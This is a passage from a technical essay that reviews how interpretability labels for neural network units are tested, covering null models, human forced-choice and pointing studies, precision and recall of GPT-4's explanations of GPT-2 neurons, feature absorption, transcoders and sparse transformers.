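Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. On average, at most about 13 of these should be false positives.

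Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal does not follow, because a latent can also miss the threshold when its signal is weak or when another latent carries the same information. The guarantee also requires copies with the right distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian, which poorly describes latents that are often exactly zero.

Even a perfect version of this test would evaluate the latents and not their labels, because it measures whether a latent helps predict sentiment. A latent that responds only to the word "dull" could pass whether it was labeled correctly as "the word dull" or incorrectly as "complaints about boredom".

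### True explanations of untrained networks

One reply to all these comparisons is that an explanation of a random network's latent can be true, because the network receives real text and preserves some of its structure. For example, "the word trainers" would probably be a faithful label for the latent in the untrained Pythia model. Heap and colleagues themselves suggest that SAEs might provide faithful interpretations of the simple computation that a random network performs.

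This is a good reply, and it limits the comparison with the dead salmon, because the fish had no response to human emotions, whereas the untrained Pythia model does respond to "trainers". The error is to conclude that the model learned something about trainers. Comparison with a null model can refute that conclusion without showing that the label is wrong.

Null models can also help researchers interpret the score of a single label. In the Gemma experiment, about 30% of latents with a random encoder scored above 0.7, so a score of 0.72 for a trained latent is weak evidence that training the encoder mattered. A score that almost no random latent reaches would be much stronger evidence. Neither score is enough to determine whether the label is correct.

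For the unit that seemed to detect multiples of 8, a comparison with untrained networks would correctly show that the unit had learned something, but the label would still be wrong. Before training, a network for addition modulo 113 represents each number by an unrelated random vector, so its units would have no regular pattern across the numbers, and the label "multiples of 8" would do little better than chance on them. On the trained unit, the label fits the numbers 0 to 49 very well.

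## Experiments on people who read the examples

To measure what a reader learns from a unit's examples, researchers show people the examples and then ask about inputs they have not seen. Comparing the unit with one from an untrained network doesn't show this. The main experiments that test people this way use image networks, where a person can look over nine examples in a few seconds.

### The forced-choice task

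Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced the usual task in 2021, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In each trial, a participant sees one panel of images that strongly activate a unit and another of images that activate it very weakly. Two new images appear between the panels, and the participant has to say which one also strongly activates the unit. Someone who guesses will be right half the time.

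The task does not require participants to say what the images have in common. They may see that a new image belongs with the others without being able to describe the shared feature, and nobody checks any description they have in mind.

Borowski and colleagues used the task to compare photographs from a dataset with synthetic images generated to activate the unit. Both helped people choose correctly, but the photographs helped more. Experts did not do significantly better than lay participants.

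### Images made to maximise a unit

The synthetic images came from feature visualization, a form of activation maximization. A program starts with random noise and calculates how the unit's activation would change if each pixel's brightness or colour changed slightly. It adjusts every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats both steps, often thousands of times.

In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert claimed that building an image from noise to activate a unit separates what causes the unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. For example, a dog's eyes nearly always appear with a dog's face, so photographs can't easily show which of the two a unit detects. This is Goodman's difficulty of constant companionship. An image built from noise need only contain whatever raises the activation.

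The simple procedure produces images full of fine, meaningless-looking patterns that the unit responds to strongly. To get recognisable images, researchers may penalise fine detail, require the image to keep activating the unit when slightly shifted or rotated, or keep it close to a learned model of real photographs. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger of these constraints bring back the risk of misleading correlations.

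One of their examples shows the method working well. A single synthetic image for one unit suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. The researchers then generated several images that had to differ from one another. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly detects fur. The dataset examples broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur.

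Another essay titled *Feature Visualization*, from Explainable Intelligent Systems, objects that researchers tuned the method by keeping changes that made the images more intelligible, so intelligible images are poor evidence that networks learn intelligible features. The essay compares this to trying different statistical analyses until one gives a significant result. It adds that nobody has conclusively shown that networks don't use the fine patterns when they classify real photographs. It still considers the images useful for exploration.

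The objection is weaker for differences between units. If the same settings produce fur for one unit and balls for another, the settings alone can't explain the difference. But the settings can still hide any part of a unit's response that looks like noise to people, in which case the human prior is built into the image before anyone reads it.

### Predicting the effect of hiding part of an image

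If synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to activate, people who have seen them should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph changes the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with units from InceptionV1. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, one with a square patch placed where it reduced the activation most and the other with the patch where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

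Each participant first saw either no reference images or nine of one type. The types included synthetic images, ordinary photographs, and photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most. People chose correctly 60% of the time without reference images, 67% or 68% with synthetic images (the paper gives both figures), and 66% to 67% with the other types. Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the rest, and the strong hint in the blurred photographs did not raise accuracy further.

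We can estimate how much of this success came from the reference images. Suppose a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

An accuracy of 60% gives k = 20%, and 67% gives k = 34%. Under this simple model, participants would have known more than half of those answers without any information about the unit.

They could do this because some general assumptions about image networks are often right. Zimmermann and colleagues tried a rule that always chooses the copy in which the main object is more visible. It was correct in 63% of trials, as was a rule that always chooses the copy whose hidden region has less visual variation. An interpreter who assumes that units detect objects will therefore make some correct predictions about units whose examples they have never seen. If researchers don't measure this baseline, they may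 credit the examples for correct predictions that came from people's prior assumptions.

The experiment doesn't support the idea that synthetic images help people understand causes better than photographs do. But the test is fairly coarse, because every patch had the same size and shape and could cover several features. Accuracy tended to rise when the effects of the two patches differed more, and it varied a lot between units. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the other participants.

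### Solving the task by elimination

In *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models* (2023), Zimmermann and colleagues extended the forced-choice task to 80 units from each of nine vision models. They concluded that larger, more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret. A 2024 follow-up replaced the participants with a program that measured how similar the images looked. Its results correlated with people's, which suggests that much of the task may require only visual matching.

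A participant can also succeed by learning what a unit does not respond to. If all the weakly activating images show corn and one of the two new images does too, the other is probably the right answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They kept the weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th of 50,000. These carry little or no information about what activates the unit.

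| Network | Accuracy in the 2023 study | Accuracy with uninformative images | Difference (points) | Difference as a share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 | 58% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26 | 57% |

Accuracy with uninformative images was significantly above 50% for both networks. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores from different networks are not comparable, and that subtracting each network's baseline reverses the ranking. But the reversal depends on the correction used. The last column divides each network's difference from its baseline by the distance from the baseline to 100%, which makes the two networks practically equal. The control still shows that ResNet-50's three-point lead isn't good evidence that its units are easier to understand.

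Participants still need some information about the unit to answer by elimination. If a neuron responds to the absence of a concept, images that activate it weakly may even show something that the top examples cannot. But "not corn" is a very incomplete explanation, and most people who see a score of 83% would assume that participants had recognised what the unit detects.

### Neurons and dictionary directions

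In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), the same group, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, used the forced-choice task to test whether people find learned directions easier to interpret than neurons. They collected the 300 images that most strongly activated each neuron, decomposed the layer's activations on these images into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. This decomposition, non-negative matrix factorisation, resembles an SAE but allows no negative weights.

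Two of the three experiments took the weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories, to make elimination harder. For example, if the strongly activating images showed monkeys, the researchers looked for images of monkeys that activated the unit weakly. If they found too few, they searched a broader category.

| Network | Weakly activating images | Accuracy for neurons | Accuracy for learned directions |
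|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Learned directions were easier to interpret than neurons in all three experiments, and their advantage increased in deeper layers. ResNet-50 and VGG16 did not differ significantly when the units were neurons, but ResNet-50 did better when they were learned directions.

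Matching the categories hardly changed the scores. This could mean that elimination gave little help even without the matching, or that the matching did not prevent it. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and judged that the control had only partly worked.

The task measures what the researchers call visual coherence, which is whether people can recognise a shared pattern and find it in a new image. The learned directions should have some advantage, because the method looks for recurring patterns in the neuron's top images and the researchers kept the most common one. They also checked that the directions influenced the network's outputs about as much as the neurons did. This makes it less likely that the patterns are irrelevant to the network, but it doesn't show that the network uses each direction as a separate concept. In the BERT study, top examples for random directions were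 coherent too. Testing people on random directions would show how much of the 85% depends on using learned directions.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

In their main 2026 experiment, Colin and colleagues no longer asked participants to choose between two images. They trained SAEs on six vision transformers and selected latents that mattered for the models' classifications. For each latent, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing which parts of the photographs activated it. Some participants then clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new photograph. Others wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

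A click scores 100 at the point of strongest activation, 50 at a point of average activation and 0 at the weakest point. The researchers used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to measure how well each description matched the strongly activating parts of the nine photographs. They called this plausibility, and the chance level was 0.19. They also measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same latent were.

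| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The two supervised models learned from photographs with category labels. The other four are foundation models, which learn from broad collections of images, with or without accompanying text, and can be used for many tasks. All four scored lower on pointing, plausibility and agreement than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size.

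People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement. The differences in confidence are small, but they are a reason not to judge labels by how sure the reader feels. Readers can each find a set of examples clear and still describe it differently.

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which are useful for the task but hard for people to understand. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that the scores depend on how localized the latents are. The models whose latents were active in small, well-defined regions had the highest scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for pointing. A latent that is active across half a photograph may represent a familiar concept, such as the type of scene, and still be hard to point to.

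The scoring itself probably didn't favour concentrated latents. Random clicks score about 35 on average if a latent's activation is above average in only a fifth of the photograph, compared with 50 if it is above average in half. But participants could sometimes score well by clicking on the most prominent object, even though the instructions warned them that the feature might be elsewhere. A group that saw the new photographs without examples, as in the occlusion experiment, would be the right baseline.

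Six models are too few to support the claim that interpretability is unrelated to capability. With so few, a correlation has to be about 0.8 in size to be statistically significant. The correlations between interpretability and performance on image classification and segmentation (dividing an image into labelled regions) were all negative, and the strongest was −0.77. The results therefore don't rule out that more capable models are harder to interpret.

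### Correct labels and correct predictions

People can name a concept correctly without being able to predict the unit's activations. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to describe two latents from a vision SAE and then predict their activations in new images. Most people identified the concepts as "branches" and "water", as did Google's Gemma language model. The correlation between people's predictions and the true activations averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. Gemma's correlations were 0.66 and 0.88, even though it worked from written captions instead of the images.

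The scores for water varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 0.31. This is understandable, because the word "water" leaves unclear whether the latent should respond to wet sand or how strongly it should respond to a distant lake. Six of the 20 test images did not activate the latent at all, and only seven participants recognised all or nearly all of these. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others. The study, with two latents and 16 people, is too small to show how common such failures are, but it suggests that a short label loses information that a longer one could keep.

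The reverse can also happen, as with the unit that seemed to detect multiples of 8. Suppose a reader with that wrong label takes a forced-choice test. Each trial shows two numbers, one with an activation above 0.9 and one with an activation below 0. The reader chooses the multiple of 8 if there is one and guesses otherwise.

On the numbers from 0 to 49, seven of the eight strongly activating numbers are multiples of 8, so the reader will be right in about 94% of trials. On the full range from 0 to 112, nine of the seventeen are, and the expected accuracy is

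(9 + 8 × ½) / 17 ≈ 76%

This is close to the accuracy people reached for neurons in ResNet-50 and VGG16. The wrong label never leads the reader to choose the wrong number, because every multiple of 8 has an activation of at least 0.71 and so is never the weak option. At worst, the reader has to guess. A pair such as 104 and 105 would reveal the error, since 104 is a multiple of 8 but has the lower activation. A test that compares only strong and weak inputs leaves such pairs out.

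A reader who predicts much more accurately than people who haven't seen the examples has therefore learned something that distinguishes the test inputs. Accurate predictions are better evidence than the reader's confidence, because they are checked against the network's behavior. But they support a particular label only if rival labels would have led to worse predictions on the same inputs.

Plausibility and agreement are even weaker evidence, because both compare a description with the examples or with other descriptions. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their plausibility score can't directly show whether a description captures the feature. Both measures would favour the description "song titles" in the imaginary corpus of songs and nested quotation marks.

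### Experts who read the label first

Researchers often see a unit's label and its examples together, as on Neuronpedia's pages. Someone who reads the label first may look for that pattern in the examples instead of working out independently what they have in common. This is a form of anchoring, in which early information influences a later judgement too much.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, observed it while testing a program that helps people review automated explanations. Three interpretability researchers used the program to examine SAE latents from Gemma 2 9B. They saw texts that activated each latent, explanations from three language models, and a summary of what the explanations had in common. One researcher read this summary before the texts.

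For one latent, the summary was the word "missing". The expert searched the texts for that idea, found few matches and marked the explanation as needing revision. The expert then noticed phrases such as "citation omitted", which express the same idea, and accepted the explanation. The same expert reversed two more judgements in this way. Here the summary led the expert to search for too narrow a version of the pattern and so to reject a reasonable explanation at first, rather than to see a pattern that wasn't there.

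The other two experts usually formed their own idea from the texts first, and Kim and colleagues report no such reversals for them. The researchers recommend that programs show the evidence before the explanations. This seems sensible and easy to do, but it rests on three judgements by one person, who may have differed from the others in other ways. Testing for anchoring properly would require choosing at random which readers see the label first.

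People who see a label first do not always accept it. Another expert found no pattern in the texts for one latent and took a suggestion from the summary, "careful examination of records". After rereading the texts with this label in mind, the expert found several that did not fit and rejected it.

The experts also had to decide when a latent had no coherent pattern. When a classifier extended each expert's judgements to all 16,384 latents, it put around 45% in this category. The figure is unreliable because each expert had assigned only 16 to 25 latents to the category by hand, and the classifier's labels often disagreed with a reference set that the researchers made later. The category may also include latents with an unfamiliar concept, like the unit from the multiplication network.

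Reading the texts for one latent at a time can also hide an exception. One latent was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". It was not active on "state", but an expert noticed this only after comparing it with a second latent that was active on that word alone. One of the experts asked for a way to type in new text and see whether a latent is active on it, which would have revealed the exception immediately.

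## Tests of explanations on inputs beyond the strongest

To find exceptions like "state" on purpose, an interpreter has to test two kinds of input that a list of top examples leaves out. The interpreter can check the label's recall with inputs that activate the unit less strongly, and its precision with inputs that fit the label, whether or not they activate the unit.

### A label that fits the top twenty

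Suppose a corpus contains a million snippets of text and a unit is active on 2,000 of them. The twenty snippets that activate it most strongly all mention coffee, so an interpreter labels the unit "coffee". In the whole corpus, 1,500 snippets mention coffee, and the unit is active on 300 of these.

| | Unit active | Unit inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions coffee | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
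| Does not mention coffee | 1,700 | 996,800 | 998,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

The label makes no mistakes on the top twenty. Over the corpus its recall is 300/2,000, or 15%, and its precision is 300/1,500, or 20%. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × 0.15 × 0.20 / (0.15 + 0.20) ≈ 0.17

The label is poor but not arbitrary, since coffee is a hundred times more common in the active snippets than in the whole corpus. The unit might, for instance, respond to descriptions of somebody's morning. It would then also be active on text about alarm clocks and commuting, but inactive on a report about coffee prices.

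The auto-interpretability score for this label depends heavily on which snippets are sampled. Suppose a detection test uses 50 active and 50 inactive snippets. If the active ones are the 50 strongest and all of them mention coffee, a scorer given only the label will classify nearly every snippet correctly. If they are a random 50 of the 2,000, the scorer will recognise about 15% of them, and accuracy will drop to about 57%.

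An interpreter needs very few well-chosen snippets to show that the label is inaccurate. Of twenty random snippets that activate the unit, only about three will mention coffee, and of twenty that mention coffee, only about four will activate the unit. A random sample of the whole corpus is nearly useless, because even 1,000 snippets would contain, on average, two that activate the unit and one or two that mention coffee.

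### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested the precision and recall of explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 of the neurons whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. By their count, about 1,700 neurons met that threshold, roughly the top-scoring 0.6% of the network's neurons.

To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each one into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active on that sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fit the explanation. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

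On average, the explanations had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 score of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 score of 0, so GPT-4 had clearly learned something about these neurons. But half of the text that activated them did not fit their explanations. A neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday evenings, inactive on one about Thursday, and active on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, explained as "color-related words", responded to violet but not to magenta.

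Across the 300 explanations in the sample, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score. GPT-4's scores were all between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak over such a narrow range. Still, a researcher could not have used GPT-4's score to tell which of these high-scoring explanations were better.

Huang and colleagues explain how a high score and a low precision can go together. GPT-4's score came from ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its explanation is "years 2000 and 2001", which has a precision of 50%. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the probability that any of the five random texts will expose the mistake is

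1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

A test that draws its inputs from the explanation would include "2001" about half the time and find the mistake at once.

The test was strict in counting any activation above zero, however weak. Some explanations were also ambiguous. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" doesn't make clear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark, and more than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contained the phrase "related to". The researchers dropped ambiguous sentences, which probably made the results better than a reader who had to guess would get. The neurons belong to a 2019 model and the explanations to an early method, so the exact error rates are out of date. But the weakness the test exposed in scoring explanations on a few top and random texts applies to any unit that is active on rare inputs.

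### Asking people about the whole range

People could do the judging instead of GPT-3.5, but having them look at every input would be prohibitively expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three people check every image in a standard test collection against a single explanation would cost about $600. Earlier crowdsourced studies showed raters only the most activating images, so they measured only recall at the top of the activation range.

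Oikarinen and colleagues measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept named in its label, over all images:

ρ = average over images x of a(x) × c(x)

Here a(x) is the activation and c(x) is 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Most images add almost nothing to this average, because the concept is absent and the neuron is nearly inactive. The researchers therefore use importance sampling. They choose images to show raters with probability proportional to |a(x) × ĉ(x)|, where ĉ(x) is an automatic estimate of c(x) from SigLIP, a model that compares images with text. A small constant gives every image some chance of selection. They then correct for the uneven sampling by weighting the images, so that one 50 times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling counts one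 fiftieth as much.

Raters also make mistakes, about 13% of the time in a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard". When a concept is rare, the images wrongly marked as showing it outnumber those marked correctly. If one image in a hundred shows a lizard, a rater who looks at 10,000 images will correctly mark 87 lizards and wrongly mark 1,287 other images. The researchers therefore combine ratings by Bayes' rule instead of taking a majority vote. With a prior of 1%, two raters who both see a lizard raise the probability to only 31%, and a third raises it to 75%. Another version of the calculation uses SigLIP to set the prior for each image.

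The main study cost $720. It covered 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers and five methods of writing labels, with 90 images for each label and two raters for each image. *Beyond Top Activations*, the 2026 conference version of the work, reports using about 13 times fewer images and 3 times fewer ratings per image, which makes the total cost about 40 times lower. The preprint had claimed reductions of 30, 5 and 150 times, respectively.

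These are the preprint's average correlations with the fixed 1% prior, so that the judgements come from people alone:

| Method | How it chooses a label | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Concept that best predicts activations over the whole range | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Concept matched to the neuron with the help of CLIP | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Language model's description of the top images | 0.158 | 0.067 |
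| MAIA | Language model that can also create and edit test images | 0.122 | 0.094 |
| INVERT | Image category that best separates high from low activations | 0.126 | 0.077 |

Linear Explanations ranked first for both networks, although it could choose only from a fixed list of concepts, while the language models could generate any label. Oikarinen and colleagues think it did best because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. The language models focused on the most strongly activating images and often produced labels that were too specific for the weaker ones.

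The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain. Each average has a standard error between 0.009 and 0.018, so the gap to second place could be due to chance in either network. The lead is larger when SigLIP supplies the prior (0.238 against 0.186 on ViT-B/16), but this version of Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to find its labels. Where the raters were unsure, the result therefore shifted towards the predictions of the same model that had helped produce the label.

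All the correlations are low. The "coffee" label has a correlation of 0.17 with whether its unit is active, which is in the same range as the winning method here. (The comparison is rough, because the image study used the strength of the activation, not just whether the unit was active.) Noise from the raters explains only part of the low correlations, since an automated version of the test without raters gave Linear Explanations 0.241 and 0.297. One concept may not be enough to describe many of these neurons. When the method could combine concepts, as in "2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat", its automated score on ViT-B/16 rose to 0.349, with fewer than two concepts per neuron on average.

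### Courts at low activation and a ball at high activation

A label can also fail on weaker inputs because the unit responds to something different there. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DINOv3, a vision model that Meta released in 2025. When one of its latents is weakly active, the images show court-like green surfaces with line markings, often without any ball. As activation rises, a tennis ball appears consistently and the surroundings vary more. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would probably label the latent "tennis ball" and miss the courts.

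These images come from a generator. The researchers took a diffusion model, which produces natural-looking images, and shifted it towards images that activate the latent. If p(x) is the probability of an image under the diffusion model and s(x) is the latent's activation on it, the method aims to draw images with a probability proportional to

p(x) × exp(β × s(x))

Setting β to 0 gives ordinary images, and raising it gives images that activate the latent more strongly. The results depend on the generator as well as the latent. When the researchers switched to a diffusion model trained only on faces, image quality fell noticeably.

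Zhou and colleagues present the tennis latent as a single example, and there is a simpler explanation for it than a change of meaning. The latent may detect tennis, with a ball as strong evidence and a court as weak evidence, just as the curve neurons in InceptionV1 respond weakly to edges. The label "tennis" would then be correct at every activation level. Photographs of courts without balls, and of tennis balls in unusual places such as a dog's mouth, would help distinguish the two explanations.

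### Several descriptions for one unit

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) gave each unit five descriptions instead of one. The method takes 1,000 texts spread evenly over the top 1% of a unit's activations and sorts them by similarity into five groups. A language model then describes each group from the 20 texts in it that activate the unit most strongly.

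The researchers test a description by having a language model write ten new texts that fit it, then comparing the unit's activations on these texts with its activations on 1,000 unrelated ones. The score is the probability that a fitting text activates the unit more than an unrelated one, so 0.5 is chance. They compare PRISM with older methods that produce one description per unit.

| Units | One description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
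|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE latents | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues base their claim of an advantage on the best of PRISM's five descriptions, while the older methods get only one attempt. Extra attempts raise the best score by chance alone. With ten fitting texts and 1,000 others, the score of a meaningless description varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the best of five independent ones would average about 0.61. The result for GPT-2 XL neurons is far above this, and the result for Llama neurons is moderately above it. In both cases, some of PRISM's descriptions must be much better than others, because a typical one does no better than the single description from an older method.

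PRISM brings no clear gain for SAE latents. The average of 0.43 looks worse than chance, possibly because the paper's scoring rule counts a tie as a failure and an SAE latent is often exactly zero on both texts.

The score also leaves out recall, the share of activating texts that the five descriptions cover together. It tests whether texts that fit a description activate the unit. The descriptions come from the top 1% of activations. When the researchers divided the activations into quarters, descriptions for the top quarter scored about as well as usual, and those for weaker activations scored lower.

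PRISM always returns five groups, which can make a simple unit look complicated. For example, OpenAI listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM described one group of its texts as quantities, numbers and time periods, and another as indefinite articles. Kopf and colleagues take this as evidence of several meanings. But "a" in "a week" gives a quantity, much as "three" does in "three weeks", so a neuron that detects the start of a quantity would produce both groups. Similarly, the unit that seemed to detect both multiples of 8 and numbers one above them had a single function.

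### Latents with arbitrary exceptions

The latent that was active on "station" and "Stanford" but not on "state" shows what Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A Is for Absorption*, named feature absorption. In feature absorption, a latent seems to track a general concept but is inactive on particular instances of it, where a more specific latent is active instead. In their original example, a latent that seems to track "starts with S" is inactive on "short", where another latent is active.

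Researchers studied first letters because the right answer is known for every token in a model's vocabulary, so they could calculate precision and recall without relying on anyone's judgement. Few other concepts allow this. Most of what researchers know about absorption therefore concerns spelling, and the rate of absorption for concepts such as "legal text" could be quite different.

*A is for Absorption* traces the effect to the pressure on SAEs to use few latents at once. Suppose the model represents "short" as s + w, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and w stands for everything else about the word. The SAE can rebuild this in two ways:

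- The "starts with S" latent contributes s and the "short" latent contributes w, so two latents are active.
- The "short" latent contributes s + w by itself, so one latent is active.

Both versions rebuild the activations equally well, but the one with a single active latent is sparser, so training favours it. The general latent ends up firing on words that start with S, except "short". The exceptions depend on which words happen to have their own latents, so a reader couldn't guess them from the concept of a first letter.

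*A is for Absorption*, by Chanin and colleagues, reports that changing the size or sparsity of the SAE does not solve the problem. It found higher rates of absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, even though researchers make SAEs wider and sparser in the hope of getting cleaner latents.

Reading more activating examples cannot reveal absorption, even if they cover the whole activation range, because all of them start with S. The label has perfect recall but imperfect precision, since the latent does not activate on some words that start with S. A short test of precision can also miss these exceptions. If the latent does not activate on five of the hundred most common words starting with S, a random sample of twenty of those hundred will miss all five about a third of the time. A better approach is to look for other latents that activate on words starting with S and test the general latent on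 those words.

### Labels that hold at lower activations

Some units have labels that stay more accurate than others' on inputs that activate the unit less strongly. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE, learns to predict a network component's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single set of activations. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared the two on several small language models. They divided each latent's activations into ten levels and took equal numbers of examples from every level, both to write explanations and to score them.

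The explanations became less accurate at lower levels for both kinds of latent, but the decline was slower for transcoders. Average detection accuracy, with 50% as chance, was also higher for an improved version that they call the skip transcoder:

| Model | SAE | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% |

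Half of the texts in each test activated the latent, so accuracy is the average of the share of active texts that the scorer recognised and the share of inactive texts that it rejected. If the scorer rejected 90% of the inactive texts for Pythia-160M, it recognised about 50% of the active ones for the SAE and 72% for the skip transcoder. That is a large improvement, but the scorer would still have missed more than a quarter of the active texts. On Gemma, the largest of these models, the gain was less than four points. Transcoders showed about as much absorption as SAEs, although the researchers describe those measurements as noisy.

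A more radical approach is to train the network so that its neurons are easier to label. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer language model trained on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 feed-forward neurons, and the network sets all but the eight strongest to zero at every token. GPT-4o mini described 100 random neurons based on their top examples. For each neuron, it then received 20 new texts, half of which activated the neuron, and used the description to predict which ones did.

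| Network | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, small | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, equally good at predicting text | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same number of neurons | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |

The small dense network is the weakest comparison because it has only a thirty-second as many neurons per layer. The dense network with the same number of neurons is a more important comparison, and it shows that most of the gain comes from sparsity, not size. The researchers also looked at examples for 20 random neurons at several levels of activation and found one specific concept for each neuron, such as planning verbs or loud noises. However, they knew which network the neurons came from and had no comparison set of neurons from a dense network.

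The same network suggests how polysemantic neurons may arise. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. A typical dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. For one dense neuron, the four most important sparse neurons had nothing in common. They dealt with the words "own", "they", "together" and "upon", each followed by a different kind of continuation. If neurons in ordinary networks are similar mixtures, that would explain why a label for the strongest component fails on the rest.

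Two features of the test favour high scores. The researchers sampled active texts in proportion to activation strength, so texts from the upper part of the range were more likely to be chosen. Children's stories are also a narrow corpus, with few of the alternative explanations to "loud noises" that more varied text might suggest. The dense networks had the same advantages and still scored poorly, so the comparison with them is still valid, but a sparse model trained on the whole web might score below 0.866.

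### Where to draw the line, and whether the network cares

Precision and recall both depend on what counts as active. Suppose that 80 of the coffee unit's 100 strongest snippets mention coffee. An interpreter who counts only those 100 as active will report a recall of 80%, up from 15%, and a precision of about 5%, down from 20%. Either threshold is defensible, because weak activations might be noise that later layers ignore, or they might add up to an important effect over many tokens, and we can't tell which from the unit's activations alone.

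The choice of inputs similarly affects measured precision. A language model asked to write twenty sentences about coffee will probably write many about cosy mornings and few that resemble commodity reports, and the "coffee" label would score higher on those sentences than on the corpus. Mistakes by the model that writes or judges the test texts are another source of error.

Even a label with perfect precision and recall describes only when the unit is active. Huang and colleagues added a causal test of whether neurons carry the concepts in their labels. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. The researchers ran the model on the same sentence with 2023 in place of 2000, but set a neuron to its value from the original sentence. If that neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

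They applied this method to groups of neurons on tasks such as converting units, changing the tense of verbs and naming capital cities, and measured how often the answer changed as expected. One group consisted of neurons whose GPT-4 explanations mentioned the relevant concept. For most tasks, changing these neurons had about as much effect as changing the same number of random ones. The exception was numbers, where GPT-4's explanations did somewhat better than chance.

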